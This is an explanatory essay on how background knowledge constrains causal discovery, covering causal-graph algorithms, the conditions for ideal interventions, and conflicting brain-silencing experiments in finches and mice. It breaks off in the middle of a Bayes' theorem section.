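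Most investigators don't know a full time order, but many know part of one. A study that follows children for years measures some variables in infancy, others at school age and others in adolescence. The order within each wave may be unknown, but nothing in a later wave can cause anything in an earlier one. Researchers call the variables in each wave a tier. Tiers can also come from other sources, such as the order of the layers in a neural network.

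*Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) gives an example with seven variables and seven links. The data alone determine the direction of only two links. The variables fall into three tiers, with two in the earliest, three in the middle and two in the latest. Two of the undirected links join variables in different tiers, so the order of the tiers determines their direction. Meek's first rule then directs two more links, each within a single tier. Six of the seven links now have a direction, which leaves two candidate graphs.

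The two extra arrows show that refining background knowledge isn't always worthwhile. Somebody might have spent months finding out which of two variables in the middle tier comes first, when the tiers and the data already implied the answer. Bang and Didelez therefore compare orderings by how many arrows they settle, which could help the designers of a study decide where to add a wave of measurements.

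They also prove that tiered knowledge needs only Meek's first rule if the starting equivalence class is correct. The other rules prevent loops, which an ordering that places every variable in a tier already does. Scattered facts about single pairs don't prevent loops in this way, and a program that uses them may have to check many paths to tell whether one variable could affect another.

With real data, the algorithm also has to rely on statistical tests, some of which give wrong answers, and an early mistake can lead to others because later tests depend on which links are left. Tiers help here too, because a program given the order can leave later variables out of the separating sets for earlier ones, so it runs fewer tests and has fewer chances to make a mistake. Bang and colleagues found in simulations that this made the results more accurate.

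### How many experiments are left to do

If observation and background knowledge leave several candidate graphs, the investigator has to intervene. In the simplest kind of experiment, she sets one variable at random and watches the others. The variable's usual causes then no longer affect it, so any direct link that remains between it and another variable must point away from it. This assumes that the intervention directly affects only that variable.

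Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out in 2005 and 2006 how many experiments it takes to identify the causal structure among N variables, if the investigator starts with no data and there are no loops or unmeasured common causes. If she randomises one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments are enough for three or more variables, and in the worst case she needs all of them. This is because, if every pair of variables has a direct link and she never randomises two that are next to each other in the causal order, her experiments can't show which of the two causes the other.

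An experimenter needs far fewer experiments if she can randomise several variables at once, independently of each other. For N variables, she then needs log₂(N) + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down. Seven variables require three experiments, and 1,000 variables require ten, compared with 999 if she randomises one at a time.

We can check the formula by giving each variable a label with one digit per experiment, 1 if the experiment randomises the variable and 0 if it leaves it free. Three experiments give eight labels. The label 111 is unusable, because we can't learn what causes a variable that is randomised in every experiment. The other seven labels work. Any two of them differ in some digit, so some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other free, which shows whether the first directly causes the second. Since the first variable's label isn't 111, some experiment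 also leaves that variable free. This experiment either randomises the second variable, which directly tests for an arrow in the opposite direction, or leaves both free, which shows whether they are linked at all. An eighth variable would require a fourth experiment.

These are worst cases, and an investigator who already knows the equivalence class can often manage with far fewer experiments. Eberhardt conjectured in 2008, and Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann later proved, that the number needed then depends on the largest group of variables in which every pair has an undirected link. If that group has c members, log₂(c) experiments, rounded up, are enough, again with any number of randomised variables in each. Fewer experiments are needed because two variables can share a label unless they have an undirected link.

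The difference can be very large. Suppose 1,000 variables form a single chain, and the data have shown the links but none of their directions. No three variables are all linked to each other, so c is 2, and one experiment that randomises every second variable is enough. If the investigator can only randomise one variable at a time, she can start in the middle of the chain. Unless the chain begins at that variable, the result shows which side it begins on and gives the direction of every link on the other side. Repeating this on the unsettled side takes at most nine experiments instead of 999, and she needs none if she already knows the time order.

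But if every pair among the 1,000 variables has a direct link, c is 1,000 and the investigator still needs ten experiments. The equivalence class then doesn't help determine the directions of the links, because such a graph has no independences to find. Most real systems probably fall in between, which is one reason to find out which links are missing before planning expensive experiments.

### A true constraint that produces a wrong graph

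All these results assume that the investigator combines her knowledge with the data correctly, which is harder than it looks. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that several widely used programs can return a wrong graph even when given a true fact and perfect data.

In one example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, and the investigator knows that X and Z have no direct link. Because that link is known to be absent, the programs delete it at the start without testing for it. Two of them, pcalg and causal-learn, then return the result that X and Z both cause Y, which contradicts both the data and the true structure.

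The programs go wrong because the PC algorithm uses the skipped test to determine which variables separate X from Z, as well as whether X and Z are linked. In this case Y separates them, and recording this would have ruled out a collider. But pcalg and causal-learn never ran the test, so they treat the separating set as empty. Since Y is not in that set, their collider step turns both arrows towards Y.

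Replacing a test result with background knowledge can lose information, even when the background knowledge is true. With three variables, for example, knowing that two of them have no direct link leaves nine graphs, including the collider and all three graphs in the chain's equivalence class. Finding that those two are independent given the third would also have excluded the collider.

A third program, Tetrad, makes the opposite mistake. It doesn't check for a collider when it has no separating set, so it misses the collider when X and Z both cause Y. A fourth, pgmpy, stops with an error if it is set to apply the knowledge during the search.

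Schubert and colleagues repair the algorithm by postponing these tests instead of skipping them. Their version first tests the pairs the investigator knows nothing about. By the time it returns to the pairs she says have no direct link, it has deleted many other links, so there are fewer possible separating sets to try. If it can't find a set that separates such a pair, it keeps the link despite her claim. But it never tests the links she says exist, so a false one stays in the graph.

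Knowledge also saves work in two simpler ways. The program can skip every test on a pair with a known link, since no set of variables will separate them. When it tries to separate X from another variable, it can leave out of the set any variable known not to cause X, because the direct causes of one of the two are always enough to separate them.

Schubert and colleagues built these ideas into five algorithms and tested them on simulated systems of 1,000 variables against the usual practice of finding a graph first and applying the knowledge afterwards. Using the knowledge during the search generally reduced the number of tests and the running time, and the estimates of causal effects were about as good. The improved PC algorithm was among those that gained most. On a realistic network of 107 variables and 150 arrows, it took prohibitively long without background knowledge, but some knowledge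 made it practical.

Background knowledge did not always reduce computation. An algorithm called SNAP, which looks only for possible causes of chosen variables, needed about the same amount of computation on most of the realistic networks regardless of how much background knowledge it was given. On simulated data with yes-or-no variables, specifying more missing links in advance made the PC algorithm slower. The pcalg program ran slightly fewer tests than the repaired algorithm, but its graphs contained many more errors, so the number of tests saved is a poor measure of success by itself.

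The researchers also gave the algorithms false information about systems of 100 variables, corrupting 10 per cent of the known links and directions and 5 per cent of the known missing links. Most of the algorithms got worse gradually, and those that examine only the surroundings of a chosen variable still ran faster with more knowledge. SNAP became almost too slow to use. For most algorithms, the estimated causal effects moved further from the truth as the amount of knowledge increased, even though the proportion of errors stayed the same. More knowledge still meant more false facts in total, and each wrong arrow can cause Meek's rules to give neighbouring links the wrong direction.

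It is hard to say whether 10 per cent is a realistic error rate. Bang and colleagues mention a study of depression in early old age in which graphs drawn by different experts and by an algorithm differed considerably. Some of the relations that only the algorithm found seemed plausible to the experts afterwards. Time order is usually much safer than expert opinion about particular causes, which is a good reason to use it first.

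### Constraints on models of a changing system

Scientists often want more than a graph. An ecologist, for example, may want equations that predict how many foxes and rabbits there will be next year. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell and Langley, 2010) describes a program called IPM that builds such models from a library of processes, such as growth, death and predation. Much like the modules in Darden's second strategy, each process keeps related parts of the equations together. If a model includes predation, it includes both the foxes' gain and the rabbits' loss, whereas a program that assembled equations term by term might include the gain without the loss.

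Bridewell and Langley found that, contrary to their expectation, a good library did not by itself keep the search manageable. When they used the program to predict the water level in Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark, a library of 16 processes allowed over 65,000 model structures, which would have taken several days to evaluate. Many made no scientific sense, and in some problems these models fitted the data better than the sensible ones.

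The missing knowledge was which processes can occur together. For the fjord, some descriptions of the wind's effect exclude each other. When Bridewell and Langley added this constraint, only 1,280 structures remained, about one in fifty of the original candidates. The best of these predicted the water level about as well as a model that an earlier program had found in a larger space of equations.

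They then built a program, SC-IPM, which accepts four types of constraint: a process must appear, several must appear together, at most one of a group may appear, or exactly one of a group must appear. Five optional processes allow 32 combinations, but a few rules of this kind can remove most of them. If one process must appear, another must not, and at least one of two others must, only six combinations remain.

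Eight trials tested an early version of SC-IPM on three problems. On artificial data, where the correct model was known, the constraints cut the search by a factor of at least 7 and improved the predictions. The program usually recovered the exact model, and otherwise found one that differed by a single process. On two sets of real data, the constraints cut the search by a factor of 7 to 19. They also improved the predictions for plankton in the Ross Sea, where the model explained 6 to 16 percentage points more of the variation.

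For a laboratory population of microscopic predators and prey, the constraints lowered that share by more than 20 percentage points in every trial. This is weak evidence against the constraints, because every model that the unconstrained program had produced for this population was implausible. Some combined processes that exclude each other, and others left out necessary ones. Later work suggested that the fault lay in the library, which allowed too narrow a range of values for quantities such as growth rates. The unconstrained program had apparently compensated for this with impossible structures. When the constraints ruled those out, the resulting poor fit exposed the error in the library.

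When adding a constraint lowers accuracy, the constraint may therefore be false, or it may be true and have exposed a mistake elsewhere. Bridewell and Langley could tell which only by inspecting the models.

### Keeping every candidate that fits

IPM and its successor look for the best models. In *A method to identify and analyze biological programs through automated reasoning*, Yordanov, Dunn and colleagues (2016) instead keep all the models that fit and look for what they have in common. Their models are networks of genes and proteins in which each component is either on or off, and a rule determines its next state from the components that activate or repress it. Biologists list the interactions that definitely exist, those that might, and the states they have observed. A program that reasons about logical formulas then finds the networks that can reproduce every observation.

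In one case, Yordanov and colleagues studied the cell cycle of budding yeast, for which other researchers had published a network with 29 interactions. They treated each interaction as optional, which gives 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 possible networks. They required only that a network pass through the known phases of the cycle in the right order and return to rest. Of the possible networks, 4,480 met this requirement, or about one in 120,000.

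The requirement reduced the number of yes-or-no questions from 29 to about 12. Yet it settled only 11 interactions individually, which appear in every surviving network. It couldn't exclude any of the others, because the published network contains all 29 and works. The rest of the information is about combinations of interactions. For example, one protein in the model activates another both directly and through a third, and the smallest surviving networks show that the network doesn't need both routes.

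Even with thousands of networks left, the method can make a prediction whenever they all give the same result. To check this, the program looks for a remaining network in which the prediction fails, and accepts the prediction if none exists. Yordanov and colleagues used this method to predict which genes' loss would stop the yeast cell cycle at particular points. All but one of the predictions agreed with published experiments. When the remaining networks give different results, the method makes no prediction, but an experiment on the case where they differ would rule out some of them.

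Sometimes no network survives, as happened with a published model of blood cell development that had 11 components and 28 interactions. The model had one gene switched off in the cells that produce platelets, although experiments showed it switched on. When Yordanov and colleagues corrected this, no network with all 28 interactions could reproduce the observations. They could restore a solution by dropping interactions, but two of those they had to drop had experimental support. They also found 12 interactions that would each restore a solution if added alone, and other researchers had reported at least three of them.

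An empty set of candidates shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. This is more useful than having a program return the least bad model without comment. Even a long list of candidates may omit the true network. A biologist who leaves an interaction off the list of possible interactions assumes that it doesn't exist, which is as strong a claim as saying that it does. Because a network must match every observation exactly, one gene wrongly recorded as "on" could also remove the true network.

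### What the graphs leave out

Feedback is common in biology, and these Boolean networks can include it because they follow the system from one moment to the next. Causal graphs as defined here can't include feedback directly, but investigators can sometimes represent it by treating a component at different times as different variables, so that A today affects B tomorrow, which affects A the day after. They then have to measure the system often enough to see these steps separately.

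The counts also assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. If each pair of variables may or may not have a hidden common cause, the 25 graphs on three variables become 25 × 8 = 200, and the 29,281 on five become nearly 30 million. Assuming no hidden common causes therefore removes seven eighths of the candidates on three variables, a larger share than the time order removes. This assumption is also much harder to justify than the time order, and knowing the time order doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both.

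McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that hidden causes are normal in science, because researchers rarely measure what drives a process and have to rely on signs of it. His example is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more illness, and cleaning them often improved health, as both this theory and the germ theory predict. More records of smells and deaths could not have decided between the two theories, so physicians needed evidence that separated the smell from the microbes. McCormick therefore considers a question about a mechanism settled only if every mechanism that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer, the standard that Yordanov and colleagues apply to predictions.

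Most methods based on independence also assume that effects don't cancel out. If A raises C directly but lowers it by the same amount through B, A and C look independent even though A affects C in two ways. Exact cancellation may be rare in general, but it is less surprising in a living body, which has many mechanisms for keeping its temperature or blood sugar constant.

An arrow also doesn't show whether a cause increases or decreases its effect, and this is often what biologists know. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (Guo and Dong, 2026) gives the example of PIP3 and Akt, two molecules in human immune cells. Experiments have shown that PIP3 activates Akt. An investigator can tell a program that a path of arrows must lead from PIP3 to Akt, but the program may still return a model in which PIP3 inhibits Akt.

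Guo and Dong also require the total effect to be positive. In their linear models, the effect along a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. If W is the matrix of direct effects, the total effects are W + W² + W³ and so on, which equals (I − W)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose A has a direct effect of −0.5 on C and an indirect effect through B of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total effect is 0.22, so A raises C even though its direct effect is negative. Knowing the sign of a total effect can therefore rule out combinations of strengths that a list of required and forbidden arrows cannot, but it need not determine the sign of any single arrow.

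Even when constraints leave only one graph, several candidate mechanisms can fit it. Both sides of the dispute over oxidative phosphorylation agreed that electron transport drives ATP production and that uncouplers interfere with it. A graph of those three variables would have been the same under either hypothesis. They differed about what lay between electron transport and ATP, which such a graph leaves out.

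## What must be known before an intervention counts as evidence

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines could work out how many experiments are needed to discover a causal structure because they assumed that an experimenter changes only the variables she means to change. Real experimenters can rarely be sure of this. A drug that silences one group of brain cells may spread to the next group, and a patient who swallows a pill also knows that a doctor is treating him. The experimenter has to believe that no unintended change explains a result before she takes it as evidence, and this is already a belief about causes.

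### Four conditions for an ideal intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, by the philosopher James Woodward, gives the example of a barometer, whose low readings predict storms without causing them. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, storms follow on 80 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others, and the barometer is always right. After a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.8. But if someone pushes the needle down on days picked by lottery, the probability of a storm on those days is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, which is the overall frequency of storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as P(storm | low) and the second as P(storm | do(low)), where "do" marks a value that somebody has set.

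Pushing a barometer's needle isn't always enough to test whether the needle causes storms. If the experimenter checks the air pressure first and pushes the needle down when the pressure is low, storms will follow her pushes even if the needle has no effect on them. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that a cause is something a free agent could use to bring about the effect. But this experimenter acts freely too, so her freedom can't be what makes an experiment good.

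Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore describe a good intervention by its causes and effects. Call the intervention I, the variable it sets X, and the possible effect Y. In a drug trial, I could be a doctor's handing out the drug, X a patient's taking it, and Y recovery. An ideal intervention meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so whatever normally determines X has stopped doing so. The investigator has to know what else could produce X. If some patients in the untreated group buy the drug themselves, the doctor no longer controls who takes it.
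2. I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The investigator has to know what else the intervention does. Patients may recover because a doctor's attention gives them hope, even if the drug is useless.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The investigator has to know how the decision to intervene came about. A doctor who gives the drug to the patients who look strongest will see them recover more often.
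4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those through which X itself acts. The investigator has to know what those other causes are, or have some reason to think that they stayed the same. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward requires I to be statistically independent of them, which also excludes coincidences, such as a hospital's improving its food in the week the treatment starts.

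The hardest condition to check is usually that the intervention affects the outcome only through the factor being tested, because any intervention has many effects and the investigator has to judge which of them could also change the outcome. The bands Harvey tied around the arm, for example, pressed on every vessel in it, and he needed the pulse to tell which ones he had closed.

None of the conditions refers to whether X causes Y. Pearl is less careful on this point. He defines an intervention as replacing the equation that normally determines X and leaving all the others intact, apparently including any that links X to Y. An investigator who wanted to confirm that she had intervened in this sense would need to know about the link she was trying to test.

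### Causal conclusions need causal premises

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the wider problem in 1989 with the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Her argument starts from the premise that statistical facts alone don't determine what causes what. Woodward gives an example with three measured variables, X, Y and Z, and unmeasured influences U, V and W. In one model, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives another model, Y = aX + U and Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Both models imply the same correlations, but intervening to set Y changes Z only in the first model.

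In the second model, the unmeasured factor U appears in both equations, so it affects both Y and Z. An investigator could reject this model by assuming that no such factor exists, but that assumption is itself causal.

Cartwright's next premise is that an association between X and Y is evidence of causation only among cases that are alike in the other causes of Y, since otherwise one of those causes might be responsible. The last premise is that choosing the right variables to hold fixed requires causal knowledge. Holding a common cause of X and Y fixed makes a misleading association disappear, but holding fixed a step between X and Y makes a real effect disappear in the same way, and holding a collider fixed can create an association where there was none. Investigators can't use the statistics to tell the common cause from the intermediate step, because the two graphs belong to the same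 equivalence class. So any inference to a cause needs at least one causal premise.

Even the programs that find causal graphs, which can recognise a collider from observation alone, usually rely on general causal premises. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that effects don't cancel out.

The argument also applies to experiments, because all four conditions for an ideal intervention are causal. This threatens a regress. If the investigator learned by experiment that the intervention has no side routes, she must have checked that experiment's conditions by another experiment, and so on without end.

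Woodward replies that an experimenter never needs prior knowledge of the relation she is testing. To find out whether a drug cures a disease, she needs to know how patients came to take it and what else the doctor did, but not whether it works. He adds that people sometimes learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to understand if they had to know the answer first.

This answers the charge that experiments are circular. It doesn't quite answer the regress objection, since a chain of premises might never repeat and still have no beginning. In practice, investigators stop at premises that they have good reason to accept without another controlled experiment. They know, for example, that a later event can't cause an earlier one.

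People know how to use many things that they don't understand. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, point out that anyone can flush a toilet without knowing what is inside the cistern. People learn "markers", which identify the systems that behave in a certain way, and "cautions" about what would damage those systems. Similarly, a biologist can rely on a drug that silences neurons, knowing which cells it works on and how far it tends to spread, without understanding every molecular step.

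Any of these premises could be false, but an investigator can test one while relying on the others. Cartwright herself thought people can learn about causes from statistics if they already know enough about other causes. Her argument is a problem only for someone who hopes to start with no causal knowledge.

This circularity is a more serious problem if Woodward's theory is read as a definition, because nobody could learn what "cause" means from conditions that already use the idea. Woodward accepts this and offers the theory as a guide to causal reasoning. In a seminar at Stockholm University, Strandin proposed rewording the theory so that nobody could mistake it for a definition.

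### How far randomisation helps

If a coin toss decides which patients get the drug, nothing that affects recovery influences who gets it, so the other causes of recovery will on average be equally common in both groups. The investigator doesn't have to list these causes or even know that they exist. This is a major advantage, since for most diseases nobody could list them all.

A researcher who assigns patients to groups by tossing a coin still has to believe that the coin has no connection with their health except through the treatment, but that is easy to accept. She also needs enough patients, because with only ten, the coin can easily put most of the young ones in the same group.

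Randomisation doesn't help with anything that happens after patients are assigned to groups. Strictly speaking, the trial measures the effect of that assignment. To draw a conclusion about the drug, the investigator has to know that patients took what they were assigned and that the assignment affected their recovery only through the drug. Doctors deal with the effect of patients' expectations by giving the other group an inert pill that looks the same. They could only think of this because they already knew that expectations can affect recovery. The method may still fail if the drug has a side effect that patients notice, since they can then guess which pill they have.

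These difficulties are often worse when the experimenter intervenes inside an animal. She can choose at random which birds get an injection into the brain, but this won't stop the injection from reaching a neighbouring area. She also can't tell from randomization alone whether a change in behaviour reflects the normal function of the area she injected or a disturbance she caused elsewhere.

### Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism

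So far X and Y have been separate things, but biologists also want to know whether a part of an animal belongs to the mechanism for something the whole animal does. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for this, which philosophers call mutual manipulability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, a part passes if it lies inside the system, some ideal intervention on the part's activity changes the system's behaviour, and some ideal intervention on the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

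For example, if an experimenter damages a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, the rat gets lost in a maze. If she puts a healthy rat in the maze, cells in its hippocampus start to fire when it reaches particular places. The hippocampus therefore passes both tests for being part of the mechanism the rat uses to navigate.

Testing in only one direction would wrongly count some things as parts of a mechanism. A person whose heart has stopped can't complete a word puzzle, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for completing word puzzles. Testing in the other direction excludes it, because giving somebody a puzzle hardly changes how their heart beats. Craver offered the two-way test only as a sufficient condition, because some parts that clearly belong to a mechanism fail it. Removing a part that has a good backup, for instance, may make no visible difference.

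The test also requires some prior knowledge of parts. In 2012 the philosopher Bert Leuridan objected that the boundaries of a mechanism depend on which things are relevant to the phenomenon, so nobody can say what lies inside it before knowing what is relevant, which is what the test is meant to determine. Craver could reply that the part only has to lie inside the animal, which is easy to check.

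But this doesn't settle what counts as one part. An experimenter who knows no anatomy might choose a cube of a rat's brain that contains half the hippocampus and a slice of the tissue beside it. Destroying the cube may well make the rat get lost in a maze, and some of the cube's cells will fire when an intact rat runs the maze. The cube therefore passes the test, although no anatomist would call it a part. The test can sort parts that biologists have already identified, but they have to identify them in some other way.

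Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a deeper objection in the mid-2010s, shortly after a similar one by Felipe Romero. A system's behaviour consists of the activities of its parts, so it can't change unless some of those activities change too. An experimenter who stops the rat from running the maze also stops some of the firing in its brain. But the running doesn't cause the firing, because the firing is part of running the maze and happens at the same time. An ideal intervention on the running could affect the firing only through the running as its cause, so this intervention isn't ideal. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", because it changes several relevant things at once. If every intervention on a whole is fat-handed, no part can pass Craver's test.

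In 2017 Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini proposed treating this difficulty as evidence. If nobody can find a way to change the behaviour without also changing certain activities, the best explanation may be that the behaviour consists of them. But experimenters may fail to separate two things only because their tools are too crude. Beate Krickel criticised the fat-handedness approach in 2018. Other philosophers, including Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke, look for regularities instead of using interventions. On their account, a part is relevant if it is a non-redundant member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the phenomenon.

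Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the test in 2021, and now treat a mechanism as whatever lies causally between an input and an output. The input to the rat's mechanism is the maze it sees and smells, and the output is the path it takes. When an experimenter puts the rat in the maze and records from the hippocampus, she tests whether the input affects the part. When she damages the hippocampus and watches where the rat goes, she tests whether the part affects the output. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about separate things, and she never has to intervene on the whole.

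This answers the charge of fat-handedness only if the two experiments concern the same activity. If running a maze slightly warms a rat's hippocampus, and damaging the connections of the hippocampus makes the rat get lost, it doesn't follow that the warmth helps the rat navigate. The experimenter has to know what the input, here the maze, does to the part, and then imitate or block that effect.

The path from input to output may also leave the animal. A rat that marks the floor with its scent and follows the trail back makes the floor part of that path, but most biologists wouldn't call the floor part of the rat's navigation mechanism. To exclude it, Craver and his colleagues still need to say what counts as inside. The revised test is also harder to apply to a rhythm that continues by itself, such as the heartbeat, because it has no obvious input.

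### Silencing and destroying an area in the zebra finch

A male zebra finch courts with a song that he learned when young and repeats almost exactly. A brain area called HVC is essential to the song and probably sets its timing. A second area, Nif, sends signals that excite HVC's neurons. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports two interventions that gave opposite answers about whether Nif helps to produce the song.

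Researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds, with syllable lengths like those of adults that had lost HVC. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides with a toxin. These birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

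A biologist who saw only the first experiment would probably conclude that Nif generates part of the song, while one who saw only the second would probably conclude that Nif has nothing to do with the song.

One explanation was that the drug had leaked into HVC. To check this, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song didn't change. A third of the dose, injected into Nif itself, had much the same effect as the full dose. They could also rule out that the birds without Nif had relearned the song, because those birds hadn't sung at all between the operation and the recovery.

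The remaining explanation was that the sudden loss of signals from Nif stops HVC from working properly, and that HVC adjusts within a day or two. Nobody had seen this after a lesion, since birds don't sing for the first day or so after surgery. The researchers implanted electrodes in 11 birds and waited for them to recover. They then passed a current through Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in four birds.

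Activity in HVC dropped immediately and came back over the next few hours. The four birds sang again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third. The current itself probably didn't cause the disturbance, because HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

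A computer model produced a similar recovery. It represented HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, the activity slowed down and often died out before the end of the chain. When the model's neurons became easier to excite, the activity reached the end again. The birds also temporarily sang more slowly and broke off more often after losing Nif. Otchy and colleagues accept that some other process could explain the recovery.

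The muscimol experiment was an acceptable intervention by Woodward's standards. The control injections made it unlikely that the drug affected the song other than through Nif, and silencing Nif changed the song, so Nif does influence it. But it doesn't follow that Nif supplies some of the song's content. Otchy and colleagues call a part "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks, and "permissive" if the behaviour only needs the part to be active at the time. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, but neither version of Craver's test distinguishes permissive parts from instructive ones.

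Otchy and colleagues could resolve the conflict because biologists had already mapped the song circuit. They knew that Nif excites HVC and that song depends on HVC, so they knew where to put the recording electrodes. They also knew what a bird sounds like without HVC, so the babbling suggested that HVC was disrupted.

The same group found a similar conflict in rats but couldn't resolve it. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex badly disrupted this skill in five rats, but rats with much larger permanent lesions in the same area could still perform it five to ten days later. One rat that had both treatments showed the same contrast. The motor cortex sends signals to several deeper structures, but nobody knew which control the skill, so the researchers had no equivalent of HVC to record from. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise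 and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that such experiments can be hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the conflict. He said the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works. A later experiment, described in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, fits this view. It used flashes of light that acted for a fifth of a second on the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC. Light on these endings changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds, but the flashes had no detectable effect on the song of four singing birds. The sample is small, and a brief disturbance may be too weak to disrupt HVC.

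A lesion can hide an area's real contribution, so lesions shouldn't in general be trusted over temporary silencing. *Methods matter*, a primer on both techniques, gives the example of two areas that control eye movements in primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Each has its own direct connection to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. An animal's eye movements soon recover after the loss of either area, but not after the loss of both. An experimenter who destroyed only one would have wrongly concluded that it does nothing. Knowing about the two separate connections should lead an experimenter to consider destroying both areas.

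Even a full recovery without an obvious backup doesn't prove that a part was idle. A reviewer's summary published with *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes an experiment that used a toxin to silence inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The finches' song quickly deteriorated and then recovered over several weeks. The evidence about Nif is stronger because in that case the song recovered within two days, without practice, and the recordings show HVC's own pattern returning. But if HVC's neurons had to become easier to excite, Nif must have been exciting them before.

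### Silencing one or both hemispheres in the mouse

The Nif case concerned the uncertain role of a single part. In a study of mice, researchers knew that the left and right anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) both mattered and wanted to know how they work together. A mouse receives a signal to lick left or right, waits, and then licks. During the wait, neurons in both hemispheres fire in a pattern that predicts which way it will lick. The review *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reports that silencing the ALM on one side during the wait makes the mouse more likely to lick towards that side.

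Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied what sustains this pattern. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the study as an example of how experiments can distinguish between possible organisations in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which draws lessons from neuroscience for research on artificial neural networks. The pattern might depend on feedback within a single hemisphere, both hemispheres might maintain it and back each other up, or each might depend on the other throughout.

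Li and colleagues used light to silence the neurons for part of the wait, to see what happened when the neurons could fire again. The candidates make different predictions about whether the pattern comes back. A fourth candidate is that some other area holds the plan and sends it to both hemispheres.

| Candidate organisation | One side silenced | Both sides silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains the pattern alone | No recovery | No recovery |
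| Each side maintains the pattern and can restore the other | Recovery | No recovery |
| Each side needs the other throughout | No recovery | No recovery |
| Another area holds the plan for both | Recovery | Recovery |
| What happened | Rapid recovery | No recovery by the end of the wait |

Only the second candidate fits both results. Silencing one side was enough to decide between the three candidates that Hu and colleagues list, but the recovery could still have come from outside the ALM. The researchers needed to silence both sides to argue against this. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each side could still maintain the pattern without the other.

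The researchers could interpret these results because they knew that the brain has two matching ALM areas, one on each side, with a direct connection between them, and that light could silence one without silencing the other. Someone who thought of the ALM as a single area would have seen a pattern that persists when half the area's neurons are silenced, and might have concluded that any half can maintain it. She would have had no reason to look for a signal from one side to the other, or to cut the callosum.

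The weak point is the fourth candidate. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* describes a later experiment that disrupted the ALM indirectly, by using light to interfere with the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The ALM's activity recovered quickly when the light went off. If the opposite hemisphere had restored it, interfering with the cerebellum on both sides should have prevented the recovery, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that other parts of the cortex or the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, may also carry the necessary information. Enough of the pattern may also have survived in the ALM itself.

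*Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that preparatory activity in the frontal cortex depends on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on the cerebellum. Both belong to loops that run from the cortex and back. Silencing the ALM on both sides therefore also deprives these structures of some of their normal input, much as silencing Nif deprives HVC. If the whole loop maintains the plan, this loss of input would prevent the pattern from recovering. The experiment counts against an outside area that can hold the plan without the ALM, but not against one that needs the ALM to do so.

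## How background knowledge changes what evidence confirms

When one half of a mouse's ALM recovers after being silenced, the recovery is good evidence that the other half restored it. The same recording is weaker evidence if a third area may also hold the plan, because that area could have restored it instead. Philosophers therefore say that evidence confirms a hypothesis only relative to background knowledge. Bayes' theorem lets us calculate how much difference that knowledge makes.

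### Bayes' theorem with the background written in

Let H stand for a candidate mechanism, E for a new piece of evidence and K for background knowledge. P(H | K) is the candidate's probability before the evidence comes in, which statisticians call its prior. P(E | H, K) is how probable the evidence would be if the candidate were true. If exactly one of the candidates H₁, H₂ and so on is true, the new probability of H₁ is:

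P(H₁ | E, K) = P(E | H₁, K) × P(H₁ | K) ÷ Σᵢ [P(E | Hᵢ, K) × P(Hᵢ | K)]

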